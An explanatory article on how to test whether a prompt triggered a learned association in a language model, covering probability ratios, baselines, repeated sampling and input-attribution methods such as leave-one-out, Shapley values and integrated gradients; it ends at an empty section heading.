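# Can we check whether a prompt triggered a learned association in a language model?

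## What does it mean to say that a prompt triggered a learned association?

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and its response to a prompt sometimes contains something that the prompt gave no good reason to expect. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) collects many such cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o continued "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". It gave eucalyptus leaves as the favourite food of a man who likes koalas, and "Stayin' Alive" as the favourite song of a doctor.

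A user who sees a reply like this may say that the prompt must have reminded the model of something. More precisely, the guess is that training left a link inside the model between yellow and school buses, and the word "yellow" triggered it. This guess is plausible and may often be right, but anyone can make the same guess about any reply. Testing it requires some idea of what a model does with a prompt.

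### How a model produces a response

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each step, the model takes all the text so far and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example with a vocabulary of three tokens. After "The dog chased", the model gives "cat", "ball" and "car" scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099.

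The program then picks one token at random, weighted by probability, which researchers call sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the step. Before turning the scores into probabilities, the program divides them by a setting called temperature, so a lower temperature makes the leading candidates more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "cat" rises to nearly 0.9, and at 2 it falls to about 0.5. At 0, the program always takes the most probable token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it.

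The model computes the scores from weights and activations. Weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are numbers the model computes while it processes a particular prompt. It does this in a stack of layers, from 12 to more than 100 by Barolo's count, and in each layer the activations at one token take in information from the tokens before it. By the last layer, the activations at the final "a" of "He works as a" may hold information from "yellow". If the model has a link between yellow and school buses, that link is stored in the weights whatever the prompt, and it can affect a reply only through the activations.

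### How training builds links

Most learned associations come from predicting text. The model assigns probabilities to the next token of a passage, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied this process using single passages. One of their 1,320 test texts, a nonsensical passage about hurricanes, ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion. They put each text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of training data and then asked the model about other things. After training on the vermilion text, the model described polluted water as often a muddy brown, "but it can also be vermilion". To measure the spread, they divided the probability of "vermilion" after training by its probability before, and averaged this ratio over prompts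 about the colour of unrelated things. The effect was much weaker for prompts about countries or jobs, so the new association ran roughly from talk of colours to vermilion.

Developers usually follow text prediction with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring system grades them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives roughly how far one update moves the probability π(y) of a token y that the model has just sampled:

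Δπ(y) ≈ η · A · π(y) · [ (1 − π(y))² + Σ π(j)² ], summing over every other token j

Here η is the step size and A, the advantage, is how much better the response did than expected. The bracket is always positive, so a good score raises the token's probability and a bad one lowers it. Suppose "ball" earns a good score in the toy example and η · A is 0.1. Its probability then goes from 0.242 to about 0.267. The change is smaller when π(y) is smaller, and a token that the model rarely writes is rarely scored. Reinforcement learning therefore tends to amplify habits that text prediction has already made fairly likely.

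OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case in ChatGPT, which began to fill its metaphors with goblins and gremlins, especially for users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That setting adds a request for playful language to the prompt. During training, a reward meant to encourage the personality had favoured outputs with creature words over those without them in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

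### What "positive" means

Calling an association positive means only that the cue makes the response more probable than it would otherwise have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives the general form, in which C raises the probability of E when P(E | C) > P(E | not C). For a language model, "not C" has to be some other prompt, called the baseline prompt. Researchers often report the size of the rise as a log-ratio score, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the real prompt to its probability under the baseline.

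The tone of the response does not matter. Longreads carries an excerpt from the journalist Kevin Roose, who had written a widely read article about an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. More than a year later a user asked a version of Llama 3, a model from a different company, how it felt about Roose, and got a rant that ended "I hate Kevin Roose." If his name makes that sentence more probable than another journalist's name would, then the association is positive, however hostile the sentence. (Roose's own explanation is that chatbots had learned to connect his name with the demise of a chatbot. That is a guess about training data, and a screenshot cannot confirm it.)

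A prompt can trigger a positive association with a concept even when it tells the model to avoid that concept. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, put "Do not think of Guam" in front of a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is. Across thousands of prompts built this way, the older models they tested became more likely to rank the wrong answer above the right one. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to avoid a concept mostly stopped naming it, but their text stayed closer to it in meaning than text from prompts that had never mentioned it.

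### Three claims in one guess

The guess about the school bus driver combines three claims. The first, dependence, is that the prompt makes the response more likely. The second, mechanism, is that the prompt has this effect through a link stored in the model. The third, origin, is that training on certain data created that link. People tend to assert all three together, but each needs different evidence.

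We can test for dependence using only the model's outputs. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave four models sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and added up the probabilities of female next tokens, such as "She", and of male ones, such as "He". They did the same for a neutral baseline, "Someone was walking down the street". On average across 124 stereotyped concepts, mentioning the concept multiplied the odds of the stereotyped pronoun by about 1.9. This is good evidence of dependence, but it doesn't show what inside the model produces the effect.

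A model's output can depend on the prompt even when the model has learned no specific link between them. If a prompt asks a model to repeat the invented word "florbine", the model becomes far more likely to output "florbine", although training is very unlikely to have linked that word to anything.

Someone with access to the weights might find the activations through which "yellow" leads to school buses, switch them off, and see the reply change, but still not know which texts created the link. For many models, they can't trace it any further because, as Barolo notes, companies that publish a model's weights do not necessarily publish its training data.

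We can also test where an association came from without knowing how it works inside the model. OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward without describing any link inside the model. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, went further and changed the training data. They had found that Olmo-3-7B, a model with public training data, solved 78% of a set of maths problems instead of 42% when they began its answer for it with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". In one late stage of its training data, "Okay" opens 83% of the machine-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. To test whether those examples created the link, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and retrained the model. When they started its answer with "Chicken", the retrained model got 37.2% of the problems right, compared with 2.4%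 after training on the unedited data.

This shows that such data can create such a link. But "Okay" still worked about as well as "Chicken" (38.3%), even though that stage of training no longer included the word. Its effect was already there before that stage began, which probably explains why it survived. The data from that stage is therefore at best an incomplete explanation of where the "Okay" link came from.

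### Why the guess must name a cue and a link

Before training, a model's weights are random numbers and its output is gibberish. Everything it does afterwards depends on learning in some sense, including its grammar, its arithmetic and its ability to repeat "florbine". "A learned association produced this reply" is therefore true of every reply, so it doesn't explain why the model gave a particular one. Gonen and colleagues concede a similar point when they say it is contentious whether their examples are surprising at all, given that models learn associations by nature.

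A guess that a prompt triggered a learned association can be tested once it names a specific cue and a specific link. For example, it might say that the word "yellow" made "school bus driver" more probable through a stored link between yellow and school buses. That could be wrong, since "He likes pink" might give the same reply. The chicken experiment shows how specific the guess has to be, because "the association with okay" covers two links there. One runs from a maths problem to "Okay" as an opening, and the edited data nearly destroyed it, cutting that opening's probability from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. The other link, from "Okay" to careful reasoning, survived.

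### What else could explain the response

The simplest alternative explanation for a response is that it was likely after almost any prompt. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, cite the tendency of models to complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "was born in" and "London" often appear together in training data. In that case, the name did not trigger the response. Baseline prompts are meant to detect this. When Chen and colleagues asked models for the likely gender of a person who passed by something stereotypically female, 34.8% of the responses were female, compared with 14.2% under the baseline. Only the difference of 20.6 percentage points can be attributed to the stereotypically female concept.

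Chance can also explain an odd reply. In the toy example, "car" follows "The dog chased" one time in ten with no special cause. A service that answers a hundred million prompts a day will produce one-in-a-million oddities about a hundred times a day, and people share the odd ones. Running the prompt again helps to rule out chance. Gonen and colleagues ran each prompt up to ten times at several temperatures, and in the Llama models the irrelevant word had the most influence at temperature 0, where there is no random sampling. Chance cannot explain their results as a whole, but it can still explain one screenshot. Suppose a reply turns up in 2 runs out of 100 under the baseline and in 10 out of 100 with the cue. The cue makes the reply five times as likely, but we can't tell which of the ten would have appeared anyway. Philosophers separate general causation (smoking causes cancer) from actual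 causation (Jill's smoking caused her cancer). "Triggered" is a claim about actual causation, but most of the evidence is about general causation.

The model may also have copied the response from the prompt. When Jiang and colleagues wrote "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" and then asked which city the tower is in, the small early model GPT-2 answered "Chicago". But copying is unlikely to be the full explanation, because words merely related to the wrong answer also led the model to it, as "France" did when the wrong answer was "French".

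The model may instead have inferred the response. If the prompt mentions that the man picks up forty children every morning, "school bus driver" is a sensible inference. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses two kinds of edit to separate recall from reasoning in maths problems. A small change of meaning should change the answer of a model that reasons, while a model that has memorised the old answer may keep giving it. A paraphrase should leave the reasoning model's answer unchanged but may disrupt the memorising model's. Chen and colleagues tested whether the models in the koala example were inferring that the man eats what his favourite animal eats. They split the prompt between two people, "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", and found that the mention of koalas still shifted the answers towards koala-related ones in all nine models,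 in four of them more strongly than when the prompt described one person. This rules out that particular inference, but it is less clear that it rules out inference altogether, because writers usually put two sentences side by side when they are related, and a model could have learned to treat them that way.

Finally, a different cue may have triggered the output. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored that fact about the author, or it may be relying on the name sounding Swedish. Saynova and colleagues built test sets to distinguish such cases. The cue may also be in the model's own reply. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) separates the influence of the prompt on a token from that of the words just before it and that of the model's earlier output. An odd word in the tenth sentence of a reply may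 therefore depend more on the ninth sentence than on the prompt.

When cues tend to occur together, it is harder to tell which one triggered the response. A falling barometer precedes storms without causing them, because low pressure causes both. The same problem could affect OpenAI's usage figures. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about games with goblins in them. Deliberately changing the cue and nothing else removes most of the problem, but this is hard to do. Chen and colleagues found that even gender-neutral concepts shifted the models slightly towards female words, which they attributed to baselines that did not quite match the wording of the real prompts.

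## How much more likely does the prompt make the response?

Dependence is the easiest of the three claims to test, because a language model computes probabilities anyway and we can often read them. We don't need to wait for the model to produce the response again. We give it the prompt followed by the response, and at each position we look up the probability of the token that actually comes next. Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of the whole response, which is the chain rule of probability:

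p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y is the response, made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. If "school" has a probability of 0.25 after "He works as a", and "bus" and "driver" each have a probability of 0.9 given the words before them, then "school bus driver" has a probability of about 0.20.

We then do the same with a baseline prompt x₀ and compare:

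log-ratio score = log [ p(y | x) / p(y | x₀) ]

A score of zero means the response is equally probable under both prompts. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the score of a response is the sum of the scores of its tokens. We can use the token scores to see which words of the response the prompt affected.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a strange response has a probability of 0.20 under the real prompt and 0.0005 under an unrelated one. Someone suspects that a particular word in the prompt triggered it. When we change only that word, the probability drops to 0.16.

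The ratio for the whole prompt is 0.20 / 0.0005 = 400, a log-ratio score of about 6.0 with natural logarithms. The ratio for the suspect word is 0.20 / 0.16 = 1.25, a score of about 0.22. In 2,000 runs of each prompt, we would expect the response about 400 times under the real prompt, 320 times with the word changed, and once under the unrelated prompt. Most of the prompt's effect therefore comes from something other than the suspect word, since the response is still four fifths as frequent when that word is changed.

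If changing a word barely affects the response's probability, we can rule out that word as the trigger only if the change removed the cue. Replacing "yellow" with "amber" would be a poor test of a link between yellow and school buses, because "amber" may act as the same cue. If the prompt mentions yellow twice, changing only one mention may also have little effect. Methods that score many parts of a prompt at once try to account for such overlaps.

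### Comparing with the average prompt

Instead of a single baseline prompt, we could use the average over many prompts. This gives a standard quantity called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ], where p(y) is the average of p(y | x′) over prompts x′

The result depends on which prompts go into the average, and nobody can run every possible prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses the response's probability after an empty prompt as a stand-in for p(y). To check this, the researchers paired each of 9,691 responses with ten prompts that belonged to other responses and averaged the probabilities. Across 26 models, the mean PMI from the two methods had a correlation of 0.81. This is decent support for using the empty prompt to compare models, which was their purpose, but weaker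 support for trusting the PMI it gives for a single response.

A small positive score for one reply is unremarkable. The model drew the reply using the probabilities for the real prompt, so the reply will tend to be more probable under that prompt than under another, whatever its content. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) defines a "persuasion score" as the log-ratio averaged over all possible answers, weighted by their probability when the context is present. This average is never negative, and it is zero only if the context doesn't change the answers' probabilities. It is more informative to check whether the strange reply scores higher than ordinary replies to the same prompt.

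### Averaging over every replacement for one word

The score for a suspect word depends on what we replace it with. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid this choice by averaging over every token in the vocabulary. Write the prompt as a, w, b, where w is the token under test, a is the text before it and b is the text after it. Their score is

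A(w) = log [ p(y | a, w, b) / p(y | a, b) ]

The denominator is the probability of the response when we know that some token sits between a and b but not which one. A language model can't process a prompt with a gap in it, so we have to build this number from others. It is a weighted average over every token v that could fill the gap:

p(y | a, b) = Σ p(y | a, v, b) · p(v | a, b)

We can read p(y | a, v, b) from the model by putting v in the gap. The weight p(v | a, b) is harder, because it depends on text that comes after the gap and the model only predicts forwards. Bayes' rule turns it into forward predictions:

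p(v | a, b) = p(v | a) · p(b | a, v) / Σ p(u | a) · p(b | a, u), summing over every token u

Here p(v | a) is the probability of v after the opening text, and p(b | a, v), which comes from the chain rule, is the probability that the rest of the prompt follows.

Suppose the prompt is "He likes yellow. He works as a" and only three words can follow "He likes", which are "yellow" with probability 0.1, "football" with 0.4 and "to" with 0.5. The rest of the prompt has a probability of 0.02 after "yellow" or "football", and practically zero after "to" because the sentence would be ungrammatical. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.002, 0.008 and 0, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0. If the response "school bus driver" has a probability of 0.10 with "yellow" and 0.005 with "football", the denominator is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.024. The ratio is then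 0.10 / 0.024, or about 4.2, whereas comparing "yellow" with "football" alone would give 20.

The ratio shrinks because the average includes "yellow" itself. It can't exceed 1 divided by the original token's weight, so the limit here is 5. If the rest of the prompt makes a word 90% certain, the ratio for that word can't exceed 1.11, however much the response depends on it. A score near zero may therefore mean either that the word doesn't matter or that it was easy to guess.

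Shilpika and colleagues tested the score on seven prompts and eight small models, from GPT-2 with 137 million weights to Qwen3 with 1.7 billion. The prompts included short stories to continue, reading questions, and "What year did Albert Einstein visit Mars?" For each model and prompt, they scored the response produced by always choosing the most probable token and the most common response in 500 random runs. Labels such as "Question" often scored high. In the newer models, most tokens with scores near zero were easy to guess from the rest of the prompt, as we would expect from the limit on the ratio.

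They also replaced each token with its most plausible alternatives and ran the models again. Replacing tokens with strongly positive or negative scores changed the response more often than replacing tokens with scores near zero. A negative score means the response would be more probable with a typical replacement. In one case, a small Llama model gave a muddled answer to a reading question that began with "Passage", and the second half of that word had a negative score. When they changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the answer became coherent.

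This is good evidence that the score detects real sensitivity, but seven prompts is a small test, and the researchers didn't know beforehand which token was responsible in any of them. The method also takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, scoring every token of a 30-token prompt requires about three million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest reducing this number by using only the most probable replacements. They also had to make the hardware repeat its arithmetic exactly, because otherwise the log-probabilities varied slightly between identical runs.

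### Choosing a baseline

The baseline determines what the ratio measures. Compared with an empty prompt, "He likes yellow. He works as a" makes almost any job more probable, because a job naturally comes next. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) uses a short baseline that keeps the type of question, usually just the end of the prompt. Here, that would be "He works as a", so the ratio would measure the effect of "He likes yellow." Using the full prompt with "pink" in place of "yellow" as the baseline gives a narrower test, which compares the two colours.

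But even a one-word edit changes more than the meaning we care about. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, so the first result doesn't by itself show that the model is sensitive to gender.

They recommend comparing each edit with paraphrases that change about the same share of the tokens, since paraphrases that change more tokens also change more answers. They applied this to 100 patient descriptions for which an earlier study had reported effects of gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests found an effect significantly larger than that of paraphrasing. Repeated runs of the unchanged prompt were too weak a baseline. Against that baseline, 14 of 24 comparisons showed an effect, but only 2 of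 those 14 still did when paraphrases were the baseline.

The stricter test can still find real effects. Yang and colleagues found that changing the gender to female in biographies of professors and nurses lowered a model's odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 40%. The change rarely altered the model's final answer, so counting answers would have made the effect look negligible. A negative result is harder to interpret, because some paraphrases slightly alter the meaning, which makes the comparison too strict.

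The same applies to the invented suspect word. If harmless rewordings move the probability of the response anywhere between 0.14 and 0.25, a fall from 0.20 to 0.16 is no evidence that the word matters.

### Long responses, other wordings and sampling settings

A long response has a tiny probability under any prompt, but we can still compare prompts by using logarithms. Small effects add up over a long response, though. If a prompt makes each of 200 tokens 2% more probable, the whole response becomes about 52 times more probable. A prompt in a chatty style could do this to any chatty reply, so it helps to look at the score of the strange words separately. Later mentions of the same idea will often have low scores even if the prompt caused the first one, because the model's own earlier words already make them likely.

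This problem is worse for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. If "yellow" leads the model to mention buses in its reasoning, the answer may be almost certain after that reasoning. Scoring the answer with the same reasoning kept in place would then show little effect of the prompt.

One answer can also have many wordings, and its probability is split among them. Suppose a cue raises the probability of "school bus driver" from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers that of "driver of a school bus" from 0.05 to 0.01. If the response was "school bus driver", the ratio is 5, but the total probability of saying that the man drives a school bus is still 0.06. If the guess is about the job, we need to add up the probabilities of all the wordings.

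Sampling settings change the ratio too. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the cue raises the probability of one from 0.05 to 0.20, a ratio of 4. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.003 and 0.059, and the ratio is about 21. At a temperature of 0, the token never appears under either prompt, so the ratio is undefined. A setting called top-p, which discards the least probable tokens at each step, can also reduce a probability to exactly zero. To explain a particular incident, we should use the settings under which it happened.

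### When the service hides the probabilities

Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can read all of its probabilities, but the companies behind the leading models increasingly withhold them. OpenAI offered them for GPT-5.2 only with reasoning switched off, according to *Using GPT-5.2*, and its guide *Using GPT-6.2* lists both probabilities and temperature as unsupported. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why the newer models returned no probabilities and was told this was intended. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documented in 2025 that a version of its service built to work with OpenAI's software ignores requests for them.

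Some services also prevent the tester from choosing the sampling settings or the response. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature and 0.99 as the only permitted top-p. Anthropic returns an error if a user supplies the beginning of that model's reply.

Asking the model to state the probability is not a good substitute. *PromptNCE* (2026) tests whether models can estimate pointwise mutual information when asked, by comparing their estimates with data from humans. Success would show that a model can identify which texts go together, but not that it can estimate how often it would give a certain reply.

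### Estimating the effect by repeated sampling

The remaining option is to run each prompt many times and count the replies that make the man a school bus driver. This also solves the problems of wording and reasoning, because we can count every such reply, however it is worded and however the model arrived at it. We should decide which replies count before the runs begin, and leave out the reply that prompted the investigation.

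If a fraction p of n runs gives a reply in the chosen class, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a difference between two prompts, we add the two values of p(1 − p)/n before taking the square root. Suppose that we run the invented prompt 500 times with the suspect word and 500 times without it, and find 100 and 80 replies in the class. The difference is 4 percentage points, and the margin is

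1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80/500 + 0.16 × 0.84/500) ≈ 0.048

The true difference could therefore be between −0.8 and 8.8 points, so we can't tell whether the word has any effect. If we ran each prompt 2,000 times and got the same proportions, the margin would halve to 2.4 points. We could then be fairly confident that the change has some effect, though we would still have to compare it with paraphrases.

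Large effects are much easier to detect. If the reply has a probability of 0.0005 under the unrelated prompt, 500 runs will most likely produce none. No replies in 500 runs means, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below about 3/500, or 0.006. With a probability of 0.2 under the original prompt, the ratio is then roughly 30 or more. Measuring the actual ratio of 400 to within about 20% would take around 100 replies under the unrelated prompt, or about 200,000 runs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the width of the confidence interval relative to the estimate as a key measure of quality, because a margin of 0.001 that is excellent for a probability of 0.2 is too wide to be useful for one of 0.0005.

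Some methods need fewer runs, but they require access to the model's internals. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied rare harmful replies. They altered a model's activations to make such replies common, then weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, left the model unchanged. They paused many replies partway through, copied those that seemed likely to end in the rare outcome and dropped some of the others, weighting the replies to keep the estimate correct on average. They estimate that simple counting would need about a million runs for an event with a probability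 of 1 in 100,000.

Counting also requires a person or a program to decide which replies belong in the class, and when the response is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false matches than real ones. If a program wrongly accepts 1% of other replies, the made-up probabilities of 0.20 and 0.0005 become about 0.208 and 0.0105, and their ratio falls from 400 to about 20.

If we don't know what to count, we can compare whole replies. The method in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) converts each reply into numbers that represent its meaning, then tests whether the replies to two prompts differ more than chance would explain. This can show that "yellow" changes the replies, but not that it makes them mention school buses more often.

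### What a large ratio leaves open

If the ratio of 400 holds up in fresh runs and against paraphrases, the response depends strongly on the prompt. But copying or inference could produce a ratio that large even without a stored link between yellow and school buses.

We also can't infer from the ratio what was in the training data. Shilpika and colleagues suggest that their Llama model did badly with "Passage" because prompts in that format were unusual in its training data. This may be right, but the model might also have done badly because its vocabulary splits "Passage" into two tokens. We would need evidence from the training data to decide between these explanations.

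## Which parts of the prompt made the difference?

Changing a suspect word tests only that word, but the trigger could be anywhere in the prompt. A prompt can run to thousands of words, including instructions that the user never sees. Input attribution scores each part of the prompt by how much it contributed to the response. Perturbation methods compute these scores by removing or rewriting parts of the prompt and running the model again. Gradient methods use calculus on the model's computations to find how sensitive the response is to each token.

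### Removing one part at a time

The simplest perturbation method, leave-one-out, splits the prompt into units such as sentences or words and removes each in turn. The score of unit s is

ξ(s) = S(x) − S(x without s)

where S is the log-probability of the original response. This is the log-ratio score again, with the shortened prompt as the baseline. (The averaging score of Shilpika and colleagues also tests one token at a time, but it averages over replacements instead of deleting.)

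This takes a lot of computation when the prompt is long. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2025) describes MExGen, which scores whole sentences first and then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. For a prompt of 40 sentences with 20 words each, scoring every word requires 800 altered prompts, but scoring the sentences and then the words of the top three requires about 100.

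MExGen also works when a service doesn't return probabilities. It runs the altered prompt and uses the similarity between the new reply and the original as S. Similarity is a rough substitute for log-probabilities. In one test on news summaries, the rankings from five similarity measures had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with the ranking from log-probabilities. Similarity could work even less well for a strange response, because a long reply may stay very similar overall after the one odd phrase has gone.

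### When the cue is two words

Leave-one-out can fail when parts of the prompt depend on each other. Suppose the prompt is "He likes yellow and driving. He works as a", and we can replace either word with something neutral. Here are three invented models and their probabilities of answering "school bus driver":

| Model | Both words | Only "yellow" | Only "driving" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
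| The words work only together | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either word is enough | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Each word helps separately | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

In all three, the two words together make the response 20 times as likely, a log-ratio score of about 3.0. If they work only together, replacing either one loses the whole effect, so each word scores 3.0 and the scores add up to twice the real total. Those scores don't show that the effect depends on having both words. If we instead start from the neutral prompt and add each word on its own, both score zero and we miss the cue.

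If either word is enough on its own, leave-one-out fails in the opposite way. Replacing one word changes nothing because the other is still enough, so both words get a score of zero. The scores add up to 3.0 only in the third model, where "yellow" gets 1.6 and "driving" gets 1.4.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, fix the adding up. They average the effect of adding a unit over every order in which we could add the units. With two words there are two orders, so

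φ(yellow) = ½ [S(only yellow) − S(neither)] + ½ [S(both) − S(only driving)]

When the words work only together, this is ½ × 0 + ½ × 3.0 = 1.5. When either is enough, it is ½ × 3.0 + ½ × 0, which is also 1.5. Shapley values no longer miss the cue or count it twice, but they give the same scores to two models that behave quite differently. To tell them apart we need a separate number for the interaction:

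S(both) − S(only yellow) − S(only driving) + S(neither)

This is +3.0 if the words work only together, −3.0 if either is enough, and 0 if each helps separately.

### Making the calculation affordable

Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of units, which for 20 units means about a million altered prompts. L-SHAP, one of two shortcuts in MExGen, alters only units close to the one it is scoring, and only a few at once, so it can miss the dependence between two cue words that are far apart.

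The other shortcut, C-LIME, fits a simple model to the results. It makes altered prompts and records each as a list z of ones and zeros, with a one for every unit that is still there. It then chooses weights w to minimise

Σ π(z) · (w · z − S(z))² + λR(w), summing over the altered prompts

Here the weights w are the scores, π gives some altered prompts more influence than others, and λR(w) penalizes complicated sets of weights. LIME, the older method that C-LIME adapts, uses thousands of altered prompts by default. C-LIME uses perhaps five or ten per unit and alters only a few units in each prompt.

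A linear model cannot represent an interaction. If we fit one to all four versions of the yellow prompt, with a constant term, equal weight on each version and no penalty, each word gets a score of 1.5 whether the effect needs both words or either is enough. In both cases, the model's prediction for each version is off by 0.75. A bad fit is therefore a useful warning, but we would not see it in a list of scores.

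Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the methods by removing the highest-scoring units and measuring how far the output moved from the original. C-LIME and L-SHAP both beat PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in a popular software library, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. But leave-one-out was nearly as good. With one small summarising model it scored 13.1, against 13.6 and 13.8 for the two more elaborate methods and 9.4 for PartitionSHAP. Interactions between the parts of an ordinary news article apparently don't matter much for ranking them. This is weak evidence about strange responses, which may result from a chance combination of several things in the prompt.

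The researchers also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which explanations seemed more faithful to the model. More chose scores computed from the similarity of the replies (57%) than from log-probabilities (35%). But log-probabilities had held up best across the automated tests, so an attribution that looks convincing is not necessarily better.

### Searching for words that matter jointly

Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *JoPA*, search for joint effects directly. Their example is "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Removing "doctor" changes little, because a patient implies a doctor, and removing "patient" changes little for the same reason. Leave-one-out would therefore rank "his" as the most important word. JoPA looks instead for the k tokens that lower the response's probability most when it masks all of them at once:

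maximise p(y | x) − p(y | x with k tokens masked)

There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 tokens from 100, so JoPA can't try them all. It computes one gradient to estimate which tokens are influential and masks the top k. Then it repeatedly swaps a masked token for an unmasked one, favouring tokens with large gradients, and keeps each swap that makes the response less probable.

The 2024 version of the paper, *XPrompt*, reports that masking three tokens chosen by JoPA in news texts left a Llama 2 model's response with 60% of its original probability. Masking three tokens chosen by leave-one-out left it with 91%, and masking three random tokens left it with 94%. The gap was smaller for Vicuna, at 32% against 38%. JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, while the leave-one-out software took 20 to 30 minutes.

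This search is better suited to cues that are each enough on their own than to cues that work only together. If "yellow" and "driving" work only together, masking "yellow" alone already lowers the probability of "school bus driver" to 0.01, and masking "driving" as well doesn't lower it further. The second token in JoPA's answer could then be almost any token.

*SPEX* (2025) estimates the interactions between parts of an input. Earlier methods could handle about 20 parts, and SPEX can handle about 1,000 by assuming that only a few of the possible interactions matter. On long inputs, its scores reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% better than scores for single parts did.

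### Using gradients

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as we nudge one of those numbers. A single backward pass through the model computes the gradients for every token, so gradient-based methods can use much less compute than running hundreds of altered prompts, but they require access to the weights.

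A gradient at the real prompt covers only tiny changes. Integrated gradients, a standard method, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x₀, often a prompt whose embeddings are all zero, to the real prompt x:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x₀ + α(x − x₀)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the output we want to explain, such as the log-probability of a token, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real prompt. Adding the results for all the numbers in a token's embedding gives the token's score. For a smooth function, the scores have a property called completeness:

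Σ Aᵢ = f(x) − f(x₀)

They add up to exactly the difference between the output at the real prompt and the output at the baseline.

For the two-word cue, let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when the corresponding word is present and 0 when it is absent. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both inputs equal α. If the words work only together, f = x₁x₂. The gradient for the first word is α, which averages ½. The second word also gets ½, and the total is 1, as completeness requires. If either word is enough, f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The gradient is then 1 − α, which also averages ½, so integrated gradients, like Shapley values, can't distinguish the two cases. But it does better than the plain gradient at the real prompt. When either word is enough, that gradient is 1 − 1 = 0 for each word, so it gives neither any credit.

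Points partway along the line don't correspond to real words, and in some models completeness fails there. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. As α changes, the model switches abruptly between sub-networks, and the gradient doesn't capture these jumps. With 200 steps along the line, the typical gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in output was 47% of that change. Keeping the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced the gap to 17%.

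The scores were still useful. Removing tokens in order of their scores worked better than removing them in random order for 91% of the output tokens tested. The size of the completeness gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking did, so completeness is a poor guide to whether the scores identify the influential tokens.

### What HETA adds

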